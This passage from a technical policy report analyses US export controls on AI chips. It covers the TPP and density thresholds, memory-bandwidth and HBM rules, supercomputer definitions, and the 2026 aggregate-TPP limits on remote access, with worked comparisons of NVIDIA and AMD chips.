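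The entry exempts chips below 4,800 TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Without this exemption, it would cover many gaming chips. NVIDIA's RTX 4080, for example, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, well above the 5.92 threshold in a.2. BIS added the exemption so that the control would not cover more and more consumer products as they improved. However, the exemption makes classification depend partly on marketing rather than only on a chip's physical properties, and customers can still install gaming chips in data centres if the chips suit the work.

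A computer that contains a controlled chip falls under 4A090. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products with only one such chip, as long as the chip had not been included to avoid a licence. BIS refused, arguing that the exemption would let people get around the chip control by putting chips into larger products.

### Is multiplying by bit length fair?

Each multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers, so TPP equals the number of bits, in trillions, that enter a chip's multipliers each second. Many chips perform twice as many operations per second when the bit length halves, because the same wires and registers can carry twice as many numbers, so their TPP stays the same. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, and its TPP is 4,992 in each case.

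Newer chips depart from this pattern. The GB300 performs about 5,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, and the higher figure counts. A customer who trains models at 8 bits gets no benefit from the extra 20,000. The H100's 64-bit arithmetic alone would give a TPP of only 67 × 64 = 4,288. The area of a multiplier circuit grows faster than the length of the numbers it multiplies, so TPP gives long numbers less weight than the chip area they require would justify.

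The amount of useful work a chip can do at a given TPP depends on the length of the numbers it uses. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can perform 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 600 at 8 bits or 1,200 at 4 bits. If a developer can run a model at 4 bits with no loss of quality, a chip just below the threshold can do up to four times as much work as it could at 16 bits. In 2022, most training used 16-bit arithmetic. By June 2026, companies were using 4-bit methods in MLPerf Training. The unchanged threshold has therefore become more permissive in practice. The gain is smaller than fourfold when rounding errors slow down learning, and parts of most models still need longer numbers.

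Regulators could instead count operations without regard to bit length. A limit of 300 trillion operations per second would then treat a chip that reached this rate only at 4 bits the same as one that reached it at 16 bits, although the first would be useless for any model that needs more precision. Cheap chips for phones and cars would also reach the limit sooner, since they mostly use short numbers. Multiplying by bit length is a reasonable compromise for a rule that has to cover both low-precision and high-precision chips, but regulators need to review the threshold as AI developers change the precision they use.

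The formula also ignores how many bits the chip uses for running totals. The RTX 4090, a gaming chip, reaches 330.3 TFLOP/s at 16 bits only if it also keeps its totals at 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, which developers often prefer for training because less accuracy is lost, the rate halves, giving a TPP of about 2,640. The official rating is still 5,285 because the highest figure counts.

Like other peak figures, TPP does not always reflect measured performance. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, higher than the H100's, but it was slower than the H100 in SemiAnalysis's matrix multiplication tests.

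### Sparsity and new number formats

Engineers can often set many of a model's parameters to zero with little loss of quality, which makes the model sparse. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip the zeros if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. They then finish in half the time, so NVIDIA advertises twice the normal rate. The H100's advertised 16-bit rate with sparsity is 1,979 TFLOP/s. An exporter who used this figure by mistake would get a TPP of about 31,700.

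Leaving sparsity out of TPP makes sense as long as most developers do not use it. But a manufacturer could design a chip that skips seven of every eight parameters, which would have the same TPP as an ordinary chip but run a suitable model up to eight times as fast. So far, the difficulty of making accurate models with that many zero parameters limits this approach more than the export rule does.

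The technical notes do not make clear how to count bit length for some newer number formats. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each number takes 4 bits, but every group of 16 numbers also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits. The notes define bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, which suggests a bit length of 4. Counting the scaling factor would raise the GB300's TPP from 60,000 to 67,500. The GB300 is far above the threshold either way, but a 12.5% increase could move a chip designed to fall just below the threshold above it.

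Other designs may escape the formula more completely. Researchers have built language models whose parameters are only −1, 0 or 1. A chip made for such models could add, subtract or skip each value without multipliers, so its maker could argue that it performs no multiply-accumulate steps. Analogue chips, which calculate with continuously varying voltages or currents, may also fall outside the formula. The 2022 entry had a separate calculation for them, but the present one covers only chips with digital processing units. Neither type competes with mainstream accelerators for training large models today.

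### Chips built to fit under the line

Manufacturers can calculate TPP and performance density before they make a chip, so they can aim for a value just below a threshold. NVIDIA has done this repeatedly for the Chinese market.

| Chip | Threshold | Chip's value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090 D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,750 | 1.0% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
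| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |

The RTX 4090 D has 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090. The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 85% less than the H100. NVIDIA would not have cut so much from products it already knew how to make unless the thresholds forced it to. The chips fall only slightly below the thresholds, which shows that NVIDIA could meet them while giving up little more than the rule required. It kept what the formula does not count, such as the H20's memory, which is faster than the H100's.

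The L20 and H20 also rely on idle silicon to stay below the density limit of 3.2. The L20 has the same die as the L40, about 609 mm², but only two-thirds of the L40's TPP. With that TPP, it would have exceeded the limit on a die smaller than 598 mm². The H20 needs at least 740 mm² to stay below the limit and has 814 mm², the same as the H100.

Very small chips could avoid the control in another way. A chip equal to a tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,582, just below the entry's lowest threshold of 1,600, so no density limit would apply to it. Ten of these chips would match the H100's arithmetic rate. Combining them in one package would not avoid the control, because the exporter would have to add up their TPP. Using them separately would be awkward, because they would have to send each other data that stays within one die on an H100, and would lose much of their speed on large models.

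According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the October 2023 definition appears to have covered the relevant chips, and widespread smuggling has replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling supports the claim about coverage, because buyers who take legal risks to get controlled chips must consider them considerably better than the legal ones. But smuggling has not fully replaced legal circumvention, since NVIDIA designed the H20 to be legal and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

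*Whack-a-Chip* recommends that the United States monitor papers, code and model weights from leading Chinese laboratories to learn what techniques they use to get the most out of uncontrolled chips. This would show officials how much work a chip with a TPP of 2,368 can do, which they cannot learn from the formula.

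## Memory and interconnect limits

NVIDIA's H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can generate text for a single user about 19% faster. That speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth (how quickly a chip can read its memory), which neither TPP nor performance density measures. The United States left memory bandwidth out of its chip controls until December 2024.

### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how memory limits a program with the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. The model needs two specifications of the chip and one property of the program, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

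Attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic rate and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the line slopes upwards until it reaches the chip's peak speed and then runs flat. The corner is at the peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth. The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its corner is at 295 operations per byte. The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s and moves 4 trillion bytes per second, so its corner is at 37.

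A program that does 100 operations per byte of memory traffic can reach at most 335 TFLOP/s on the H100, a third of the chip's peak. On the H20 it can reach the full 148 TFLOP/s. The H100 is then 2.3 times as fast, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. With 30 operations per byte, the H20 is faster, at 120 TFLOP/s against the H100's 100.

These figures are upper limits because the model assumes that the chip reaches its advertised bandwidth and calculates while data is moving. Real programs do not fully achieve either.

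### Generating text on three chips

A language model generates text one token at a time, and a conventional model uses all of its parameters, or weights, for each token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 GB, far more than the fast memory on the processor itself can hold. The chip therefore has to read all 70 GB from its main memory for every token, so the maximum speed for a single user, in tokens per second, is the memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB.

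| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4,800 | 69 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 57 |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. Arithmetic speed hardly matters when each one-byte weight read from memory is used in only one multiplication and one addition. At two operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

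One read of the weights can serve a whole group of users, so the arithmetic done per byte read grows with the size of the group until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The next table gives the maximum tokens per second for the whole group, counting only the weights.

| Users served together | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 2,190 | 1,830 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 14,140 | 2,110 |

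Whether the H20 or the H100 generates text faster depends on how many users share the chip. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With 256 users, the H100 is nearly six times as fast.

Conversation length also matters, because a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights, this store takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 3.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Each user needs a separate store, which the chip has to read again for each new token. After loading the weights, the H100 has room for three such conversations, the H20 for seven and the H200 for 21. With that many conversations, their maximum output is about 130, 300 and 720 tokens per second, respectively. The H20's maximum is more than twice the H100's, mostly because it has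 room for more conversations. An operator can recover much of the H100's lost output by spreading the model over several H100s, which leaves more of each chip's memory free for conversations.

When reading a prompt, by contrast, a chip can process all the tokens together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 1.4 quadrillion operations, which take at least 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. Arithmetic speed usually limits training too, because training also processes many tokens at once.

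### Measured results

MLPerf results show how memory affects the speed of chips with equal TPP. NVIDIA reported that in the March 2024 inference round, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 45% faster than the H100. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth, but that was not the only cause of the speedup. Its larger memory let it serve more users at once, and NVIDIA credited up to 14% extra speed to a cooling design that let each H200 draw up to 1,000 watts instead of 700.

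NVIDIA did not enter the H20 in that round. In 2025, the SGLang project, which develops free software for running language models, published results for DeepSeek's largest models on H100s and H20s. Both tests involved serving many users at once.

| Server with eight chips | Reading prompts (tokens per second) | Generating text (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 |

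The H20 server generated text at 26% of the H100 server's rate. The tests used clusters of different sizes, and the H20 test used prompts of about 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, which slows generation. Even so, the H20's single-user advantage did not appear in these results. The H20 still did considerably better than its TPP, which is 15% of the H100's, would predict, so neither arithmetic nor bandwidth alone explains the result.

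### Links between chips

The roofline model can also cover the links between chips, by counting the bytes a chip exchanges with other chips instead of with memory. The H100's links carry 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction. To run at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 must perform about 2,200 operations for each byte it receives from another chip. The H20 has equally fast links but much slower arithmetic, so it needs only about 330. A program that leaves H100s idle during transfers between chips may therefore keep H20s fully occupied. However, a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed, and dividing a job among more chips creates more traffic between them.

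The delay on a link can also limit performance. If an operator divides the 70 GB model among eight H20s, each chip reads only 8.75 GB per token, which takes 2.2 milliseconds and would allow 457 tokens per second for one user. But in a typical model with 80 layers, the chips have to combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds and the rate drops to about 264 tokens per second. The messages are about 16 kilobytes each, so nearly all of that added time is delay, and doubling the bandwidth would barely help. A rule based on gigabytes per second does not account for this delay.

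### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The two-part chip test of October 2022 included a 600 GB/s limit on links but excluded connections to memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that limit a year later, so the chip entry contained no bandwidth measure for more than a year afterward.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, an interim final rule of December 2024, brought memory bandwidth into the rules by adding paragraph 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack contains several memory dies, linked by vertical connections through the silicon. Chip makers mount these stacks beside the processor in the same package, where very wide connections can carry far more data than the wiring on a circuit board.

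According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the paragraph covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Exporters need a licence to send it to Macau, to countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5, which includes China), or to companies headquartered in any of these places. The density is the bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or its package. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, has a bandwidth of 819 GB/s and an area of roughly 120 mm², so its density is about 6.8. A GDDR7 memory chip from a gaming card has a bandwidth of 128 GB/s and a package area of roughly 170 mm², so its density is about 0.75. The threshold therefore separates the two technologies by a wide margin, and it does not depend on how much memory a buyer orders.

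BIS also created License Exception HBM, which allows some exports of memory with a density below 3.3 without an individual licence. The conditions are meant to stop buyers from reselling the memory. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the site that packages the chip. The finished chip generally may not exceed the thresholds for TPP and performance density. If the number of stacks shipped and the number in the finished chips differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it within 60 days if it cannot.

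The control mainly affects chips that China designs itself. Huawei, for example, needs HBM for its Ascend chips, and in 2024 nearly all the world's supply came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. But the control covers only memory that is not yet packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could still ship China the H20, which has 96 GB of HBM in each package.

### The H20 licence requirement

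On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The government imposed this requirement by writing to companies, without changing 3A090 or publishing a threshold. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it had memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s. The H20 far exceeds the memory and combined limits.

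NVIDIA's next gaming card for China fits those reported limits. The RTX 5090 D had a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. In August 2025 NVIDIA introduced a second version with the same processor but only 1,344 GB/s, 4% below the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s. NVIDIA had similarly designed earlier chips to fall just under the TPP thresholds.

Controls imposed by letter can take effect quickly, but they are hard for the rest of the trade to apply. A distributor who has not seen the letter cannot check a data sheet against the letter's limits.

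### The January 2026 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published explicit limits in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (15 January 2026). The limits determine how officials review an application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau, not whether the chip needs a licence. If the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials review the application case by case, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. For other chips, they apply a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

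The notes to the rule define two kinds of bandwidth:

- *Total DRAM bandwidth* is the combined rate, in GB/s, at which the chip exchanges data with DRAM, the standard type of working memory. It includes HBM in the same package and memory outside it, such as the GDDR chips on a graphics card.
- *Interconnect bandwidth* is the combined transfer rate, in both directions, over all the chip's inputs and outputs. It includes the connection to the server's main processor but excludes connections to other chips in the same package.

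Some chips can use their links to reach another processor's memory. If the exporter has already counted this traffic as interconnect bandwidth, it does not count again as DRAM bandwidth. All other DRAM traffic counts as DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is, so the exporter cannot leave it out of both totals.

But the rule limits only DRAM bandwidth. Applicants must state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption, but the rule sets no maximum for these. A chip with 6,000 GB/s of its own memory bandwidth could read another 900 GB/s through its links and still have an official DRAM bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. An independent American laboratory must confirm the performance figures before export.

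The definition also excludes SRAM, the faster memory on the processor die. The first chip from the American company Groq keeps a model's weights entirely in SRAM, which it can read at about 80,000 GB/s. It has no DRAM bandwidth to declare and its TPP is about 6,000, so the official figures do not reflect how fast such chips generate text. Each chip holds only 0.23 GB, so the 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them, which makes such chips expensive for large models.

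The table shows how six chips compare with the limits.

| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H100 | 15,824 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% |
| H200 | 15,824 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 5,300 | 82% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

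BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and describes the policy as covering the H200 "and its equivalents". The limits are much closer to the MI325X's specifications than to the H200's. The MI325X's TPP is 82 points below the 21,000 limit, which BIS probably set by rounding up AMD's figure. The H200 is about a quarter below the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, so a new chip could have 30% more arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than the H200 and still qualify.

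Other parts of the rule make it harder to design a chip for this gap. According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but it limits each product's exports to China and Macau to half of the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. This excludes chips sold only in China, such as the H20, even though the H20's performance is well within both limits.

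The TPP limit can also exclude a chip because of its speed at a precision its buyer may not need. A hypothetical half of a GB300, with one processor die instead of two, would perform about 2,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, for a TPP of 20,000, and its memory would move 4,000 GB/s. Both the TPP and the memory bandwidth are below the limits. But the chip would perform 7,500 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, for a TPP of 30,000, and the limit applies to the higher TPP.

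The major November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres did not obviously change this policy. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of main changes mentions a change to the January limits. The new data centre control uses TPP but no measure of memory bandwidth, and it excludes HBM sold separately.

### How fast arithmetic and memory have grown

A limit on bandwidth will age at a different rate from a limit on arithmetic. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (January 2026), Emanuele Del Sozzo and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. They used theoretical peaks because no benchmark covers the whole period. For each specification, they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth:

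Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is the specification, t is the year, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The specification's doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by β.

| Specification | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 16 bits | 1.43 |
| Arithmetic at 32 bits | 1.67 |
| Arithmetic at 64 bits | 2.05 to 3.79 |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 |

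The range for 64-bit arithmetic exists because some chips have many 64-bit circuits and others have few. At 16 bits, the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads grew by about 32% a year. This kept moving the corner of the roofline to the right, so more programs became limited by memory.

The steady curve smooths over a jump in 2016 and 2017, when NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits and then specialised matrix circuits, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. The curve uses the 32-bit rate for older chips. The ratio has grown much more slowly since the jump. It roughly doubled in eight years, from 139 operations at 16 bits per byte read from memory on the V100 of 2017 to about 280 on the B300 of 2025. Most of the recent growth in arithmetic relative to memory has come from shorter number formats, which also reduce how many bytes a chip must read. An official who relied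 on the long-term trend would probably overestimate how quickly memory is becoming the bottleneck.

The team also estimates that the January policy could cut the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best chip available to restricted countries from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both numbers match ratios of TPP. The paper lists the B300 at 14,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 56,000. That is 23.6 times the H20's 2,368 and 3.54 times the H200's 15,824.

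The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.5 times |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits | 15 times | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |

Access to the H200 reduces the gap from 15 times to 2.3 times for a developer who trains at 16 bits, but makes very little difference when generating text for one user. If officials approved the MI325X, the gap in TPP would be 2.7 times. The paper calls the chips on the lower side of the gap "uncontrolled", but the H200 still needs a licence, which officials can refuse.

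### Arguments over memory limits

Supporters of memory limits argue that export rules should not count only arithmetic, because generating text has become too important. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued this in 2025 when it opposed H20 exports. Reasoning models and multi-step agents generate far more tokens per request than earlier chatbots did. Generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the successful ones to improve it. A chip that is poor at conventional training can generate those attempts while faster chips update the model's weights.

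The strength of this argument depends on how many users share a chip. The H20 beats the H100 when few do or when conversations are long, but a large Chinese cloud company can group hundreds of users together, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. The SGLang results suggest that under heavy load the H20 produces about a quarter of the H100's output. A memory limit therefore restricts fast responses and long conversations more than the total amount of text a country can generate.

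Developers can also reduce the need for bandwidth. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the single-user ceiling on every chip. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that a new design cut its model's store of intermediate results by 93%. Its V3 model uses a small share of its parameters for each token, so the chip reads much less data for a single user. Such techniques weaken a fixed bandwidth limit just as 4-bit arithmetic weakens a fixed TPP threshold.

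Buyers can get around a limit on each chip's memory bandwidth by using more chips. Two H20s together have as much memory bandwidth as one B200, and link delays cancel only part of the benefit. A limit on the HBM that reaches China restricts the total instead. If Huawei can obtain only a million stacks in a year, the chips it builds from them can have at most a million stacks' worth of bandwidth, however it divides the stacks among chips. The HBM control, 3A090.c, is therefore better targeted than a bandwidth limit on finished chips, as long as China cannot make HBM itself.

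In September 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next Ascend chip, both with memory of its own design. One has 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth and is for processing prompts. The other has 4,000 GB/s and is for generating text and training. The faster version would match the H20's bandwidth without imported HBM.

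## Counting computing power across clusters and data centres

Companies can get around limits on individual chips by buying more slow chips or renting chips abroad, so US rules also count the computing power of whole installations. They do this in two ways. The rules use total theoretical speed, in PFLOP/s, to define which installations are supercomputers. They also use aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips.

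### The definition of a supercomputer

In October 2022, alongside the first control on AI chips, BIS defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 PFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An exporter needs a licence to send many kinds of chips and computers, including ones far below the thresholds in 3A090, if it knows they are for a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

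The limit of 41,600 cubic feet is calculated from racks 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet, enough floor space for 400 racks measuring four feet by four. The space may include gaps between racks and may extend over several floors. Without a volume limit, all the computers on a large campus might together count as a supercomputer.

The H100 performs 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, so about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold, and they fit in fewer than 50 racks. Many newer AI chips have little 64-bit hardware and reach the 32-bit threshold first. A rack of 72 GB300s performs about 0.1 PFLOP/s at 64 bits and 6 PFLOP/s at 32 bits, so 1,000 racks would be needed to reach the 64-bit threshold but only 34 to reach the 32-bit one. About 4,500 H20s, at 44 TFLOP/s each, would also reach the 32-bit threshold, so the risk officials cited when restricting the H20 in 2025 was realistic for any large Chinese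 buyer.

It is not entirely clear whether NVIDIA's TF32 format counts towards the 32-bit threshold. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the chip multiplies numbers of only 19 bits, so the H100 runs about seven times as fast in TF32 as in true 32-bit arithmetic. If TF32 counted, about 400 H100s would meet the definition of a supercomputer. The definition uses the term "single-precision", which suggests that TF32 does not count.

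Fast servers in the same room are not necessarily one computer. In a note to the definition, BIS explains that a supercomputer typically has thousands of "closely coupled" cores networked in parallel and draws enough power to need cooling. Engineers usually call cores closely coupled if they exchange results often enough to work on one problem together. The note sets no minimum bandwidth or maximum delay, so an exporter has to judge whether a data centre qualifies. Unlike the guide to APP, the note does not exclude standard networks.

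Industry complained that a customer can upgrade an installation above the control threshold after a sale. Suppose a distributor delivers servers for a 70 PFLOP/s installation, and a year later the customer adds 40 PFLOP/s from a competitor. The distributor broke no rule if it had no reason to expect this. But the control also covers maintenance and repair, so the distributor now needs a licence to send controlled spare parts. It may not know this, because it cannot see what the customer bought elsewhere.

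### Aggregate TPP and the AI Diffusion Rule

Aggregate TPP is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's TPP, added up over all types. A customer with 500 H100s and 100 GB300s has

500 × 15,824 + 100 × 60,000 = 13,912,000.

The sum does not depend on how the chips are connected or whether they are in use.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to regulate chip exports by total computing power. This interim final rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies. Most other countries would each have received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

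An exporter could ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one recipient without a licence. That is almost exactly 1,700 H100s, so officials probably started from a number of chips and converted it. These exempt orders did not count against the national quota, and thirty recipients who each used the full exemption would together have received more than the quota in one year. The limit was annual, so a recipient could have accumulated 5,100 H100s over three years.

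Companies could also leave the national quota by becoming approved "national validated end-users". According to BIS, chips that it approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's quota. An approved end-user would instead get its own allocation in that country, and its chips would no longer count against the quota. The national quota therefore limited only one channel of supply and did not measure all the computing power in a country.

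The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had drafted it without formal consultation. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

### The threshold for remote access

The rule that rescinded it uses aggregate TPP for a different purpose. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that exporters needed a licence to ship to it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore,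 which serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself, which was already illegal.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide licence applications case by case. The table shows how many chips of one type fit within this limit and within the old exemption for small orders.

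| Chip | TPP | Within 26,900,000 | Within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 5,388 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1,699 | 758 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 448 | 200 |

Three racks of GB300s (216 chips) exceed the new threshold. A single rack of Rubins, NVIDIA's newest chip, may also exceed it. NVIDIA advertises 35,000 TFLOP/s per chip at 4 bits for training and 50,000 for inference, where the chip compresses data as it works. A rack of 72 Rubins therefore comes to 10.1 million TPP at the training rate and 14.4 million at the inference rate. The technical notes to 3A090 do not clearly cover this kind of compression.

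A Chinese laboratory could repeat one of the best-known training runs of 2024 without putting the operator it rents from over the threshold. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months, though the laboratory would have little capacity left for the experiments that precede such a run.

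The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre starts to provide more than the permitted amount of computing power after the chips arrive. Centres that exceeded this amount before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one after that date risk losing access to further exports.

It is less certain whether the computing power of several customers should be added together. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in one building, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so it could support counting them separately or together.

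### Linked data centres and recommender systems

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If three sites each provide 300 H100s to the same Chinese company, each supplies 4.7 million TPP and none needs a licence unless the sites are linked, in which case the rule counts their combined 14.2 million TPP.

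Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes clusters that have outgrown single data centres and the networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to join sites in different regions. A rule that counted only the computing power in one building would miss such a cluster. But the test depends on how operators run their networks, which an exporter cannot learn from a data sheet. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could also rent from three unrelated companies, which would make it hard to train one large model but would hardly affect text generation, because each site can answer its own requests.

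The exception for commercial recommender systems raises a similar problem inside a single site. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,500 to recommend products and 500 to train a language model. If only the 500 count, the total is 7.9 million TPP and the operator needs no licence. If the retailer then reassigns 300 chips from recommendations to training, the total rises to 12.7 million with the same hardware. To apply the exception, the operator has to know what its customer's programs do, and customers usually keep that confidential.

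### First reactions

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method among the main points to raise. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable".

Suppliers have acted without waiting for the comments. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers of NVIDIA chips refuse to supply neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of their capacity goes to Chinese companies. Those sellers have in effect lowered the limit from 12,000,000 to zero. A seller can check compliance with a complete ban more easily than it can check a customer's share of a data centre, and the seller loses little if other buyers want the same chips.

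According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), NVIDIA had tried another measure a few weeks earlier, telling cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Revenue is a poor guide to computing power, because a very large cloud company could meet that condition and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese customers, while a small one could fail it with a single rack.

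Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that suppliers and investors are backing away from anything related to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of their article, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure comes from one firm's tracking over about two weeks, and some delayed deals may go ahead once operators obtain licences. Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. Servers with 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, so the estimate is on the order of a thousand times the rental threshold. A limit on remote access does not address chips already in China.

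### Equal totals, unequal work

Two groups of chips with almost exactly the same aggregate TPP can have quite different specifications:

| | 758 H100s | 200 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 11,994,592 | 12,000,000 |
| Peak at 16 bits (PFLOP/s) | 750 | 500 |
| Peak at 8 bits (PFLOP/s) | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Peak at 4 bits (PFLOP/s) | No 4-bit circuits | 3,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2.5 million | 1.6 million |

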